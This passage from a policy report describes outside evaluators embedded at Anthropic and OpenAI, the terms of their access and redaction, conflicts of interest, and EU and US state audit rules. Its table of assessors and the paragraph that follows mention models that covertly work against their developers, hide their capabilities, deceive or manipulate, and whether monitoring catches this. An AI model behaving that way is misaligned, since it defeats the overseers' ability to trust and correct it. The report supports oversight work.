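Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs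 them.

Anthropic gave up its veto over the METR team's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the content. These terms are clearly better than those of the February review, but they don't guarantee that outsiders can check METR's reasoning, as the heavy redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic's pace showed.

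Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. NDTV describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. It is in the first tier, so Anthropic could still block publication of its review.

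Accenture's position is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own standards. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

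Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It names four organisations, each with its own subject:

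| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly a test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation |

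None of the listed assessors is assigned to check a model's capability level, such as whether GPT-6 Astra belongs at "Critical" or a later model at "High". They may still find evidence that bears on a level, for instance if a model hides what it can do.

The assessments are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Apollo's terms, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can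 report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. Assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues, correctly on the published terms, that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

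Employees also have to feel able to speak to auditors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, an employee who fears dismissal is less likely to tell an auditor that a rating left out an inconvenient test.

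### What the rules require

These arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026 in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The rules in Europe and the American states require less than the full procedure above.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to regulating capability levels. Companies can sign it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as its tendency to behave in certain ways. They must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. But each company writes its own tiers, so one developer's second tier may describe a much more dangerous model than another's.

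The code also asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It makes exceptions for models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and for companies that searched early and still couldn't find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An outside test can reveal an error in a rating, but it doesn't audit how the company arrived at that rating.

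As of July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits and given the public a way to report misconduct, but it didn't require developers to commission an audit. Bills often change before they become law, so an auditor in California should work from the enacted text.

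Illinois was the first state to require audits, with a law known as SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. To count as independent under the bill, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer except a fee that doesn't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must also give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

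Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden writes that it covers the developer's obligations under the act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the law, limits it to the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes an audit of the framework requirements. It adds that developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

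On either reading, the law requires an audit of compliance, not an independent rating of the model. Suppose a developer's framework lets it rule out a capability by surveying its staff. If the developer runs and reports the survey as the framework prescribes, an auditor could find full compliance even if the lowest answer the form offered was "under 50%". The auditor might recommend a better survey, but a finding of compliance wouldn't mean the rating was right.
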